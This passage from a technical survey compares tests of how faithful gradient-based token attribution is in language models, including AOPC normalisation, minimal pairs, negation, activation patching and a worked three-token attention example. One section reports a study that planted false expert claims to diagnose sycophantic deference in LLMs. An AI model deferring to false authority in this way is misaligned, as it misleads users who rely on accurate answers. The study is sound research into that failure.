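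The BoolQ scores also point to a problem with the measure, because a value above 1 means that removing some tokens changed the prediction more than removing all of them. The prediction from an empty text is therefore a poor stand-in for a prediction made with no information, and dividing by $H_0$ can inflate one dataset's influence on the average. The corrected measures still zero out embeddings, so the validity problem remains. Texts that keep the same number of words can also differ in how much information they keep, since one name may be more informative to the model than ten function words.

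### Comparing scores across models

In the table above, Temperature Scope has an AOPC of −1.86 with Qwen2.5 1.5B and −1.32 with LLaMA-3.2 1B on the same dataset. This doesn't mean that its maps are more faithful for Qwen. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why with two linear models that each have four inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

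The correct attributions are the coefficients. Removing inputs from the largest coefficient down lowers $f_1$ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for a comprehensiveness of 0.75. For $f_2$, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for a comprehensiveness of 0.90. Both attributions are correct, but the second scores higher because $f_2$ relies mostly on one input.

Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can produce for the same model and text, and rescale:

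$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{high}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}$$

Both linear models then score 1 on comprehensiveness. Real models also have different limits. On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but poor for the second.

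Across five datasets, normalising the scores often changed the ranking of models but mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model. The rank correlation between the original and normalised scores ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 for models and from 0.81 to 0.99 for methods. This problem therefore probably has little effect on comparisons between methods in the Jacobian Scopes table, but it could distort comparisons between its rows.

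Trying every order is impossible for all but the shortest texts, so Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders at each step. With a beam of 5 and a model of 110 million parameters, searching a 512-token text took about ten minutes. News articles needed a beam of 1,000. The search also masks tokens, so an order may reach the upper limit because the model handles the masked text badly, rather than because the order removes the tokens the model used for its original prediction.

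*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a normalisation that takes less compute, for models that process images and text. It rescales the removal curve so that the intact input is 1 and the fully altered input is 0. This corrects for how far the output can fall but not for how many tokens the model uses. The curves for both linear models above already run from 1 to 0, so their scores would still be 0.75 and 0.90.

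### Pairing disruption with recovery

Removing a token can make the model fail even if that token doesn't carry the evidence for the answer. Testing whether the top-ranked tokens can also support the answer by themselves helps distinguish these cases. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, do this with two scores. Disruption is the probability of the correct token after they zero out the top-ranked tokens, so lower is better. Recovery is the probability after they zero out everything else instead, so higher is better. They average each score over different numbers of tokens and subtract disruption from recovery to get a total.

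Their own method, LTP, sends the target word's row of $W$ backwards through a partly frozen network and splits the credit between the content that tokens supply and their effect on attention and gates. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B on SQuAD, where the answer is in a paragraph, and on IMDb movie reviews:

| Method | SQuAD: disruption | Recovery | Total | IMDb: disruption | Recovery | Total |
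|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.6 | 52.4 | 1.8 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 50.0 | 46.7 | −3.3 | 84.5 | 84.6 | 0.1 |
| Input times gradient | 34.1 | 63.2 | 29.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 17.9 | 79.5 | 61.6 | 81.3 | 92.4 | 11.1 |
| LTP | 17.7 | 92.5 | 74.8 | 69.3 | 99.5 | 30.2 |

The two scores complement each other on SQuAD. LTP and Integrated Gradients are almost equal on disruption, but LTP's highest-ranked tokens support the answer much better on their own than those of Integrated Gradients.

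The recovery test is even further from normal text than the removal test, since it may zero out most of a paragraph. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing can cause artefacts. As a check, they compared LTP with activation patching, which swaps in vectors from another run of the model. The two sets of scores had a linear correlation of 0.80 across 1,024 attention heads. This is reassuring about the heads, but they didn't do the same check for input tokens.

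The plain gradient is no better than random here, although it was close to the best methods in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Part of the reason may be that the SQuAD and IMDb tests remove tokens only from the paragraph or the review, and leave the question and instructions intact. Gradients may be better at finding the tokens that give a prompt its structure than the relevant words within a passage. This can't be the whole explanation, because on a third dataset of short factual statements, where every ordinary token was removable, the plain gradient had a total of only 10.8, compared with 8.6 for random rankings.

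The two studies also use different models and measurements. Liu and colleagues measure log-probability after removing at most 20% of the tokens, while Jantsch and colleagues measure probability over a wider range. A fall in probability from 1% to 0.001% is large in log-probability but negligible in probability. Running both tests on one model, with the same removable tokens and both scales, would show which of these differences is responsible.

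## Testing whether the scores follow meaning

Suppose that deleting "France" from "The capital of France is" makes "Paris" much less likely. The deletion removes the meaning of "France", but it also removes a capitalised noun after "of", shortens the prompt by one token, and moves "is" one position earlier. Any of these changes could account for the drop. Replacing the embedding with zeros keeps the length and positions the same, but it gives the model an input unlike those it was trained on.

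To isolate meaning, a test has to change the meaning and keep everything else the same, or do the reverse. If the model's output doesn't depend on what a word means, a faithful attribution shouldn't either. The test therefore has to establish first how the model behaves, and then whether the scores match that behavior.

### Minimal pairs

We can test the scores by replacing "France" with "Italy" and running the model again. If both words are single tokens, the prompt's length and token positions stay the same. The logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" should go from positive to negative. We can compare the observed change in this difference with the earlier first-order forecast, $v^{\mathsf T} J_t\,(x'_t - x_t)$, where $v = w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}$. The influence score has no sign, so testing it takes more swaps. We replace each content word in turn and check whether words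 with higher scores produce larger changes.

Passing this test shows that the model distinguishes the two words in this context and that the scores reflect how strongly it does so. But almost any edit can change a prediction. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of the model's answers changed. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, 14.1% changed. Without the paraphrase result, the gender-swap result would look like evidence of gender bias.

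They therefore compare each targeted edit $p'_i$ of a prompt $p_i$ with a paraphrase $p''_i$ that changes a similar share of the tokens:

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p'_i) - d(p_i, p''_i)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the distribution over answers moved. The edit has an effect of its own only if $\Delta_i$ is reliably above zero on average. With this baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant on MedPerturb, a medical dataset for which an earlier study had reported effects of gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues still found a clear gender bias on a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

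Equal rates of changed answers don't prove that gender has no effect, because the two kinds of edit may change different answers. The direction of the change is more informative than the rate. A paraphrase might make "Paris" a little less likely, but it shouldn't turn the answer into "Rome". In the best minimal pairs, therefore, the changed meaning requires a specific new answer.

One can also keep the text and change the output word. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) compares the score of a sentence's subject for the correct verb form with its score for the incorrect one, and counts a higher score for the correct form as a success. For input times gradient, this amounts to checking whether the subject's score is positive for the correct form's logit minus the incorrect form's. The length of the gradient can't be used this way because it is never negative.

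### Paraphrases

Rewording a text without changing its meaning should leave the high scores on the same content. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* tests this by changing text from active to passive voice, matching the words of the two versions, and computing the rank correlation between their scores. HETA's ranking was more stable than those of the other attribution methods tested.

A score can pass this test even if it is unrelated to the model. If we scored every word by its number of letters, the matched words would keep their scores and the correlation would be 1. A faithful attribution can also fail the test, because it should change if the model is sensitive to the wording. The test is therefore most useful on paraphrases that leave the prediction unchanged, and alongside minimal pairs, on which the letter-count score would fail.

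### Deletion and negation

Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, introduced the term "semantic faithfulness" for a property of models. A semantically faithful model gives an answer when the text supports it and stops giving it when an edit removes that support. It also answers two equivalent questions in the same way. (Madsen and colleagues use the term differently, for whether a label correctly describes an internal variable.)

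They tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on CoQA, a set of stories with questions and human-marked evidence for each answer. They cut each story off after the evidence, so that later sentences couldn't repeat it, and then deleted the evidence. If this removed the answer phrase from the story, they added it back at the end, because the models could only choose phrases from the text. One story became "Alan works in an office. park." The right response to "Where does Alan go after work?" was then "unknown".

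The table shows how often, in percent, the larger models gave the original answer. For the last two columns, the researchers also trained the models to answer "unknown" on stories with deleted evidence. The last column uses a full sentence that GPT-3.5 wrote around the answer instead of the loose phrase.

| Model | Evidence present | Evidence deleted | Deleted, after extra training | Deleted, after extra training, answer in a sentence |
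|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 5.1 | 32.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 5.5 | 19.5 |

Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not cause these answers, meaning that the models would have given them anyway. But only 1.26% of CoQA's training questions had "unknown" as their answer, so the models had little reason to learn to abstain, and "park" was an obvious guess for a question about a place. A model can also use the evidence when it is there and guess when it isn't. The extra training has a similar problem, since BERT's jump from 5.1% to 32.9% suggests that it had partly learned to spot the loose phrase.

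In their negation test, which doesn't depend on abstaining, they rewrote the evidence so that the story contradicted the original answer. For example, "there lived a little white kitten named Cotton" became "there lived a little kitten named Cotton. Cotton was not white." The words "white" and "Cotton" are still there, but the answer to "Was Cotton white?" is now "no". Accuracy fell by about 20% for all the models.

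To test an attribution with negation, one can use a signed score to explain the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If the model uses the sentence's meaning, "not" should get a negative score. But "not" could also get a negative score if the model outputs "no" whenever "not" appears nearby. Negating an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the colour of a barn, would reveal this.

Another of their tests concerned which property belongs to which object. If a blue car is in front of a red house, the answer to "Was the car red?" should be "no". Swapping "blue" and "red" changes the answer but keeps the same words, so the test separates meaning from word choice unusually well.

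Chaturvedi and colleagues also prompted two InstructGPT models, which are decoder models like those in the other attribution work discussed here. Both did very well on objects and properties but had similar trouble with deletion and negation. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies counterfactual answers to newer decoder models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. It uses each model's own counterfactual answers to label whether a piece of information was influential, and trains the model to state its influences correctly. Its attributions are written statements, but the same labels could be used to score gradients.

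### Agreement with human highlights

Comparing the scores with words that people marked as evidence would measure plausibility, so it cannot replace the interventions, as the deletion results show. When BERT-large gives the same answer with and without the marked evidence, a heat map that highlights the evidence matches the annotators perfectly but would be a poor guide to what happens when someone removes it. A map that highlights the question's phrasing could describe the model better even if it matches the annotators badly.

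The annotations mark the words a person would need to answer. They are evidence about faithfulness only if an intervention shows that the model's answer depends on the same words.

### Planted clues

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by adding a clue to the text themselves. They then know where the clue is, but they still have to check that the model uses it.

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, planted false claims by invented experts in multiple-choice questions. A prompt might describe a professor's credentials and then state that the correct answer is A, when it is B. They ran five decoder models with 8 billion parameters on 855 such prompts in each of six layouts. For the letter that the model chose, they computed Integrated Gradients scores $A(t)$ and measured the share of positive score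 on the expert's text:

$$\text{ASI} = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{authority}} \max(0, A(t))}{\sum_{t \in \text{authority}} \max(0, A(t)) + \sum_{t \in \text{question}} \max(0, A(t))}$$

In 29 of 30 combinations of model and layout, the share was higher when the model agreed with the expert than when it gave the correct answer. The difference was significant in 24. When the model agreed with the expert, the claim in the expert's text scored higher than the credentials. Nguyen and colleagues left the opening text out of the calculation because the first tokens of a prompt can get very high scores regardless of their meaning.

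The result is consistent across models, but it may not reflect the expert's authority. The letter being explained appears in the expert's claim when the model agrees with the expert, but only among the options when the model answers correctly. Copying a repeated letter would therefore raise the expert's share in the first case, no matter who had mentioned the letter. A control sentence that names the same letter without endorsing it would separate copying from deference. The "agreeing" group also includes questions on which the model would have picked the expert's wrong option anyway.

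HETA's own planted test joins a passage from a story to a passage that answers a science question, and checks which passage gets the score. In addition to the scale problem described earlier, the test always puts the relevant passage second in its 2,000 texts. A preference for recent tokens therefore improves a method's result, and a high score on the first token lowers it. This may partly explain the negative results for Integrated Gradients, from −0.28 to −0.41. A model may also be able to answer that photosynthesis happens in leaves without using the passage. Testing the passages in both orders would fix the first problem, and using invented facts would fix the second.

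*XU-RS* (2026) uses pairs of questions about fictional medical conditions, one with a decisive test result and one without. One of its checks aligns the text that the two versions share, then runs Integrated Gradients from the version without the result to the version with it. Since the method multiplies each gradient by $x_t - x'_t$, every unchanged token scores zero. The test result therefore receives nearly all of the score, even if it barely affects the model.

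A model can also use a clue that is meaningless for the task. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews so that a name predicted the label. Interventions showed that later attention heads picked up the names and changed the prediction. A new attribution method based on such heads separated these names from harmless ones better than existing methods. A high score on a planted name is faithful here because the model used the name, although an actor's name doesn't indicate whether the film is good.

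### Known grammatical evidence

Ordinary sentences contain grammatical clues, so researchers don't have to insert any. In "The sister of the doctors writes", the singular "sister" determines the form "writes". Like Yin and Neubig's work, *NormXLogit* (2024) assigns a one to each token that determines the answer and a zero to every other token, then compares this list with the list of scores.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, built a set of 29,000 natural examples of this kind. They explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verbs, and counted how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

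| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| Gradient length | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Input times gradient | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| LRP with attention weights held constant | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |

The length of the gradient ties for first with BERT but is barely better than random with Llama. This matches its poor results on SQuAD in the tests by Jantsch and colleagues and conflicts with its good results in the removal tests by Liu and colleagues.

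The top-two rule may understate how well the gradient identifies the subject. If the beginning-of-text marker and the last word took the first two places in every sentence, the subject could never count as a hit. Arras and colleagues also report the average of one divided by the subject's rank, which was 0.366 for the gradient with Llama. A subject that always ranked third would score 0.333. Repeating the test after adjusting for position would show whether the gradient misses the subject or only ranks it behind the same few tokens each time.

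AttnLRP's score of 0.884 is good evidence that it can find the word that controls the verb, if the model relies on the grammatical subject. But the test only concerns whether a noun is singular. "Sister" and "brother" require the same verb form, so a method could pass the test and still be insensitive to the rest of what the noun means.

### Models with a known algorithm

Some models run a known program, so we know which tokens matter. *Tracr* (2023) compiles short programs into a transformer's weights. One could compile a program that finds a marker and copies the word after it, then check whether an attribution gives credit to the marker as well as the copied word.

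Such a test can put gradients at a disadvantage. If a compiled head gives almost all of its attention to one position, its output $o$ almost equals that position's value $V_j$, so the derivative with respect to the attention score, given earlier as $s_j(V_j - o)$, is close to zero. The marker's gradient along this path then nearly vanishes, even though the marker decides which word the head copies. A trained model with less extreme attention might not have this problem.

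Passing tests on compiled models is also limited evidence that the scores follow meaning, because compiled programs are far simpler than language models and don't involve meaning in any rich sense. *Tracr* describes such tests as a minimum requirement.

### Activation patching

Activation patching runs a real model on both texts of a minimal pair, copies one internal vector from the second run into the first, and measures how much the prediction changes. If the texts differ only in "France" and "Italy", the result shows where the model carries that difference.

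Each vector needs its own run, so researchers often use a gradient to estimate the effect. If $h$ and $h'$ are the vectors from the two runs and $F$ is the target, the estimate is

$$\Delta F \approx \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\right)^{\mathsf T}(h' - h)$$

This is called attribution patching. According to *RelP* (2025), it takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the vectors together. *RelP* replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation to make the estimate more accurate.

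Comparing the estimate with real patching directly tests whether the two agree, and the result depends heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) makes this comparison in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, so a gradient method that works in one model needs to be checked again in another. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists two known causes of failure: effects that cancel out, and patches that move a unit into a region where it behaves differently.

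Other kinds of score can also differ from patching results. *reward-lens* (2026) measures how much each part of a reward model, which rates the quality of answers, adds directly to the final rating. It reports six rank correlations between these contributions and patching effects, none above 0.3. Some parts in late layers added a lot to the rating but made almost no difference when patched.

Jacobian-based scores can also mislead when they agree well with patching, because the self-repair that Edin and colleagues found can cause both methods to miss an effect. Both methods then score each of two duplicate positions as unimportant, although patching the two together would change the answer.

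### Randomised weights

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a weight-randomisation test in 2018 that doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test by randomising one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and uses rank correlation to compare each new map with the original. A second version trains a model on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the properly trained model. Sarpong and Commey call both checks necessary but not sufficient.

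Some attribution methods still fail randomisation tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a test that randomised the last three layers of an image classifier. The maps from a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the maps made before randomisation, so they hardly depended on what those layers had learned.

Passing this test is weak evidence that the scores follow meaning, because random weights destroy everything the model learned, including skills unrelated to meaning, such as comma use. A failure also needs careful interpretation in a language model, because early tokens have more paths to the prediction whatever the weights are. The gradients of a trained and a random model may therefore both be high at the start of the text, and both maps may be correct. It is better to remove the effect of position before comparing the maps.

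### Gradients used to select training data

Some related methods look for influential training examples by comparing gradients of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, not its input tokens. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and JSON. The gradients had a noise-corrected cosine similarity of about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same type of format, but about 0 between different types of format for the same benchmark. In data that an existing method had selected for a multiple-choice benchmark, answers consisting of a letter were 3.7 times as common as in the original pool. This is partly expected because the loss covers only the answer. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), the usual loss gradients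 gave the highest scores to irrelevant item names and ranked a correct source document 1,499th out of 1,500. *DATE-LM* (2025) warns that earlier benchmarks rewarded shared wording, so they could hide such problems. These results don't show that input attributions follow form over content, but a similar experiment could test this by varying a prompt's format and meaning independently and measuring how each affects the scores.

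### Why scores that add up guarantee so little

Integrated Gradients has appealing mathematical properties, and one might hope that these make case-by-case tests unnecessary. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that they don't. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Complete.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baseline.
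- **Linear.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & x \le 0.5 \\ 3 - 2x & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which model they have. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because adding $f$ to a function of the other features gives the same scores as adding $g$.

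The general theorem concerns a user who sees the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses about how the model responds when one feature changes near the input. It has two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the input and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region of interest. The second is that the possible models include ones that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, a condition that reasonably large neural networks meet. Let specificity be the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of accepting the second when it is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

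$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin achieves equality, so in the worst case the scores are no help.

The scores could work better on trained models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on eight datasets of tables and images. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated Gradients was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tables but not on the images.

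*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features carry overlapping information, as words in a text often do.

Integrated Gradients can still be useful for language models despite these theorems. In tests on SQuAD by Jantsch and colleagues, it found the relevant words far better than plain gradients did. But the first theorem shows that satisfying the two properties isn't enough reason to trust a score. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes. Replacing a word is usually a much larger change, so plain gradients have no guarantee there either.

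They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This is often practical for text. Trying five replacements for each word of a 200-word prompt takes 1,000 forward passes, or a little over a minute at the 0.069 seconds per pass that Liu and colleagues measured. For a prompt of many thousands of words, gradient scores can help decide which words to replace first. The sample should also include some low-scoring words, because the gradient can miss words that matter.

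## One prediction worked through by hand

Liu and colleagues recommend using the length of a logit's gradient to analyse bias. In their main example, they gave LLaMA-3.2 1B a short description of a person and scored the input tokens for two possible next words, "liberal" and "conservative". The logit of "liberal" was most sensitive to "Columbia", and the logit of "conservative" to "the South". They present this as a sign that the model may be politically biased.

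### What the published maps show

The highlighted token changed with the target, which counts in the maps' favour because a token that made the model more sensitive in general would probably have scored highest in both.

This isn't enough to support a claim about bias. The score has no sign, so "Columbia" could be lowering the logit of "liberal". Each map also explains only one logit, so "Columbia" might raise the logit of "conservative" as well, perhaps by nearly as much. A signed score for the difference between the two logits would settle both points. Liu and colleagues ran removal tests on their benchmarks, but they report none for this text, and they didn't replace "Columbia" with another university to see whether the prediction changed.

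The maps may also leave out the tokens with the highest scores. *JacobianScopes*, the scoring code for the method, skips the first two positions by default. A map made with this setting can't show whether an attention sink in those positions would have outranked "Columbia".

The same gap affects another of their examples, a detective story of about 50 tokens in which the murder weapon could be a cleaver, a shovel or a screwdriver. They report that LLaMA-3.2 3B correctly links each suspect to the relevant clue. "Correctly" here means that the map matches what a reader would infer, so this is a test of plausibility. A better test would be to swap the shovel for another tool and check whether the suspect the shovel had pointed to became less likely.

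### A model with three tokens

It is hard to tell why LLaMA ranks one token above another, so we use a made-up model in which we can compute everything. Its numbers don't come from LLaMA or any other trained model.

It has one attention head and three tokens: a first token that acts as an attention sink, "and", and "Columbia". Each token's embedding is a pair of numbers, an attention score $s$ and a value $a$. (In a real model, learned matrices compute both from a much longer embedding, and the attention score also depends on the token that is doing the attending.) The output is the average of the values, weighted by the softmax of the attention scores:

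$$o = \sum_t w_t\, a_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

We read $o$ as the logit of "liberal" minus the logit of "conservative".

| Token | $s$ | $a$ | $e^s$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 3 | 0 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| "and" | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| "Columbia" | 1 | 2 | 2.72 | 0.114 |

The exponentials add up to 23.80, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The output is

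$$o = 0.844 \times 0 + 0.042 \times 0.2 + 0.114 \times 2 = 0.237$$

so "liberal" is about 1.27 times as probable as "conservative". All the support for "liberal" comes from the values of "and" and "Columbia", and nearly all of that from "Columbia".

### Why the first token has the longest gradient

The gradient for each token has two parts. Changing the value moves the output in proportion to the token's weight, and the derivative with respect to the attention score is the one given earlier for a softmax head:

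$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_t} = w_t, \qquad \frac{\partial o}{\partial s_t} = w_t\,(a_t - o)$$

| Token | $\partial o / \partial s$ | $\partial o / \partial a$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | $0.844 \times (0 - 0.237) = -0.200$ | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| "and" | $0.042 \times (0.2 - 0.237) = -0.002$ | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| "Columbia" | $0.114 \times (2 - 0.237) = 0.201$ | 0.114 | 0.231 |

By gradient length, the first token is almost four times as influential as "Columbia". Most of its score comes from the 0.844, which is the effect of nudging its value away from zero. The head gives this token so much weight that any nonzero value there would have a large effect. But its value is zero. If the token is a marker that begins every text, no edit to the wording will change that value, so the score correctly measures sensitivity to a change that doesn't happen.

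The attention parts are nearly equal and opposite, at −0.200 and 0.201, because adding the same number to all three attention scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The three derivatives must therefore sum to zero, and the one for "and" is tiny. The weight on "Columbia" falls when the first token's attention score rises and increases when its own score rises.

If we skip the first token, "Columbia" leads with 0.231 against 0.042, and the heat map looks much like the published one. This shows how much a default setting can change the heat map, but it doesn't show that LLaMA works this way.

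### The other derivative rules

With one more decimal place to avoid rounding errors, the usual input-times-gradient scores are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{First token:} \quad & 3 \times (-0.1998) + 0 \times 0.8438 = -0.599 \\
\text{"and":} \quad & 0 \times (-0.0015) + 0.2 \times 0.0420 = 0.008 \\
\text{"Columbia":} \quad & 1 \times 0.2014 + 2 \times 0.1142 = 0.430
\end{aligned}$$

The first token still has the largest score in absolute terms, but the score is now negative. The unsigned version from Liu and colleagues' benchmarks gives 0.599, 0.008 and 0.304, which ranks the first token above "Columbia" without showing that the two work in opposite directions.

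The detached Jacobian freezes the attention weights, so each token's contribution is its weight times its value. The contributions are 0, 0.008 and 0.228, which sum to the output. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros divides the same total differently because the attention weights change along the path from the baseline to the input.

| Quantity | First token | "and" | "Columbia" |
|---|---|---|---|
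| Length of the gradient | 0.867 | 0.042 | 0.231 |
| Input times gradient, summed | −0.599 | 0.008 | 0.430 |
| Integrated Gradients, summed | −0.401 | 0.031 | 0.607 |
| Attention frozen | 0 | 0.008 | 0.228 |
| Change in output when zeros replace the token | +0.958 | −0.008 | −0.228 |

Near the empty input on the Integrated Gradients path, all three gradients in the constructed model have a length of about one third, because the head weights the tokens equally. In LLaMA, Liu and colleagues saw the earliest tokens dominate there. That pattern must depend on something the constructed model lacks, such as normalisation, position or many layers.

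### Why removing the first token raises the output

The last row of the table comes from replacing one embedding at a time with $(0, 0)$ and running the model again. Without its high attention score, the first token has $e^0 = 1$ in place of 20.09, and the exponentials add up to only 4.72. The weights become 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576, so

$$o = 0.212 \times 0 + 0.212 \times 0.2 + 0.576 \times 2 = 1.195$$

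which is 0.958 higher than before. The weight that the sink had absorbed goes mostly to "Columbia", and "liberal" is now 3.3 times as probable as "conservative".

The first token weakens whatever evidence the other tokens supply, for either side. It has no political content, so its negative scores are not evidence against "liberal". If "Columbia" had a value of −2, removing the first token would lower the output from −0.220 to −1.110, and the first token's input-times-gradient score would change sign, from −0.599 to +0.557.

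Frozen attention gives the first token a score of zero, so it misses this role completely. Input times gradient correctly predicts a rise, but it predicts 0.599 when the actual rise is 0.958. For "Columbia" it overestimates the change, predicting a drop of 0.430 when the actual drop is 0.228. This prediction adds the loss from setting the value to zero (0.228) to the loss from reducing the attention (0.201). But once the value is zero, the amount of attention the token gets hardly matters, so the prediction counts nearly the same loss twice.

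The result also depends on whether a token is replaced with zeros or deleted. A zero embedding has an attention score of 0 here, so it still gets some weight. Deleting a token removes it from the softmax, and the changes in output are then +1.279, +0.002 and −0.227. Replacing "and" with zeros lowers the output because it removes a value of 0.2, but deleting "and" raises the output because 0.2 was below the average of 0.237.

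Removing the sink from a real model can damage the prediction, as it did in one of Barbero and colleagues' small models. The constructed model has no later layers that the removal could disrupt.

### Changing what "Columbia" means

Now suppose we replace "Columbia" with a university that has the opposite political reputation. The new name has the same attention score and sits in the same position, but its value is −2. The weights don't change, so

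$$o = 0.042 \times 0.2 + 0.114 \times (-2) = -0.220$$

The output falls by 0.457 and changes sign, so the model now favours "conservative".

This is the only test here that bears on meaning. A second model could have an embedding table that gives every university the pair $(1, 2)$, whatever its reputation, so that it responds only to the fact that the text names a university. On the original text, the two models have the same embeddings and the same head, so every number in the table above is identical for both, and no gradient, frozen contribution or zero replacement could distinguish them. The swap does distinguish them, because the second model's output stays at 0.237 while the first model's changes.

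The swap also needs a control. Swapping in a university with a similar reputation, with a value of 1.8, would lower the original model's output by only 0.023. If an equally careful pair of swaps in LLaMA had effects of about the same size, the prediction would depend on the particular name, not on the university's political reputation.

The first-order forecast for the swap to −2 is $0.1142 \times (-4) = -0.457$, which is exact because the output is a linear function of the value when the attention scores stay fixed. Real replacements usually change the attention scores as well. If the new university had an attention score of 0 instead of 1, the forecast would be −0.658, but the output would fall by only 0.318. The model's prediction would still reverse, so the forecast would have the right direction but about twice the right size.

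The equivalent test for the published example would take only a few forward passes. It would use several universities of each reputation whose names have the same number of tokens. "The South" could be tested the same way, using other regions.

### What to report with an attribution

A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret a map like the one for "Columbia":

1. The target, such as the "liberal" logit or "liberal" minus "conservative".
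2. The derivative rule and its settings. For Integrated Gradients, these include the baseline and the number of points on the path. *JacobianScopes* uses 10 points by default, although its documentation gives 100, and Liu and colleagues used 20 in their benchmarks.
3. How the vector for each token became one number. For Fisher Scope, the code squares the length that the paper defines, so a token with three times the influence gets nine times the score. The ranking is the same, but the shading can look very different.
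4. The treatment of special tokens and early positions, with their scores listed even if the map leaves them out.
5. What replaced each token in the removal test, and how far the output moved in each direction. Deletion and zeros disagreed about the sign for "and".
6. The meaning test: which words the researchers swapped, what answer each swap should have produced, and how much the control swaps changed the output. If they ran no such test, the map supports a claim about sensitivity only.

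## Reading concepts from averaged Jacobians inside the model

A map that highlights "Columbia" doesn't show which concepts the model associated with the word. The model might have represented a university, a part of New York or a political leaning, and any of these could have changed the prediction. The Jacobian lens is a way to identify the concepts in a hidden state partway through the network. It uses the same kind of derivative as before, but differentiates with respect to a vector inside the model and averages the result over many texts.

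Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They work at the AI company Anthropic and tested the lens mainly on the company's Claude models.

### How the lens works

Let $h_{\ell,s}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $s$, and let $h_{L,t}$ be the residual stream after the last layer at position $t$, which is either the same position or a later one. Every such pair of positions has its own Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over all the pairs in each of 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, and then over the texts:

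$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\, s,\, t \ge s}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

This gives one matrix per layer. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, apply the model's final rescaling and unembedding matrix, and list the tokens with the highest scores. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score of a single token, whose row of $W$ is $w$:

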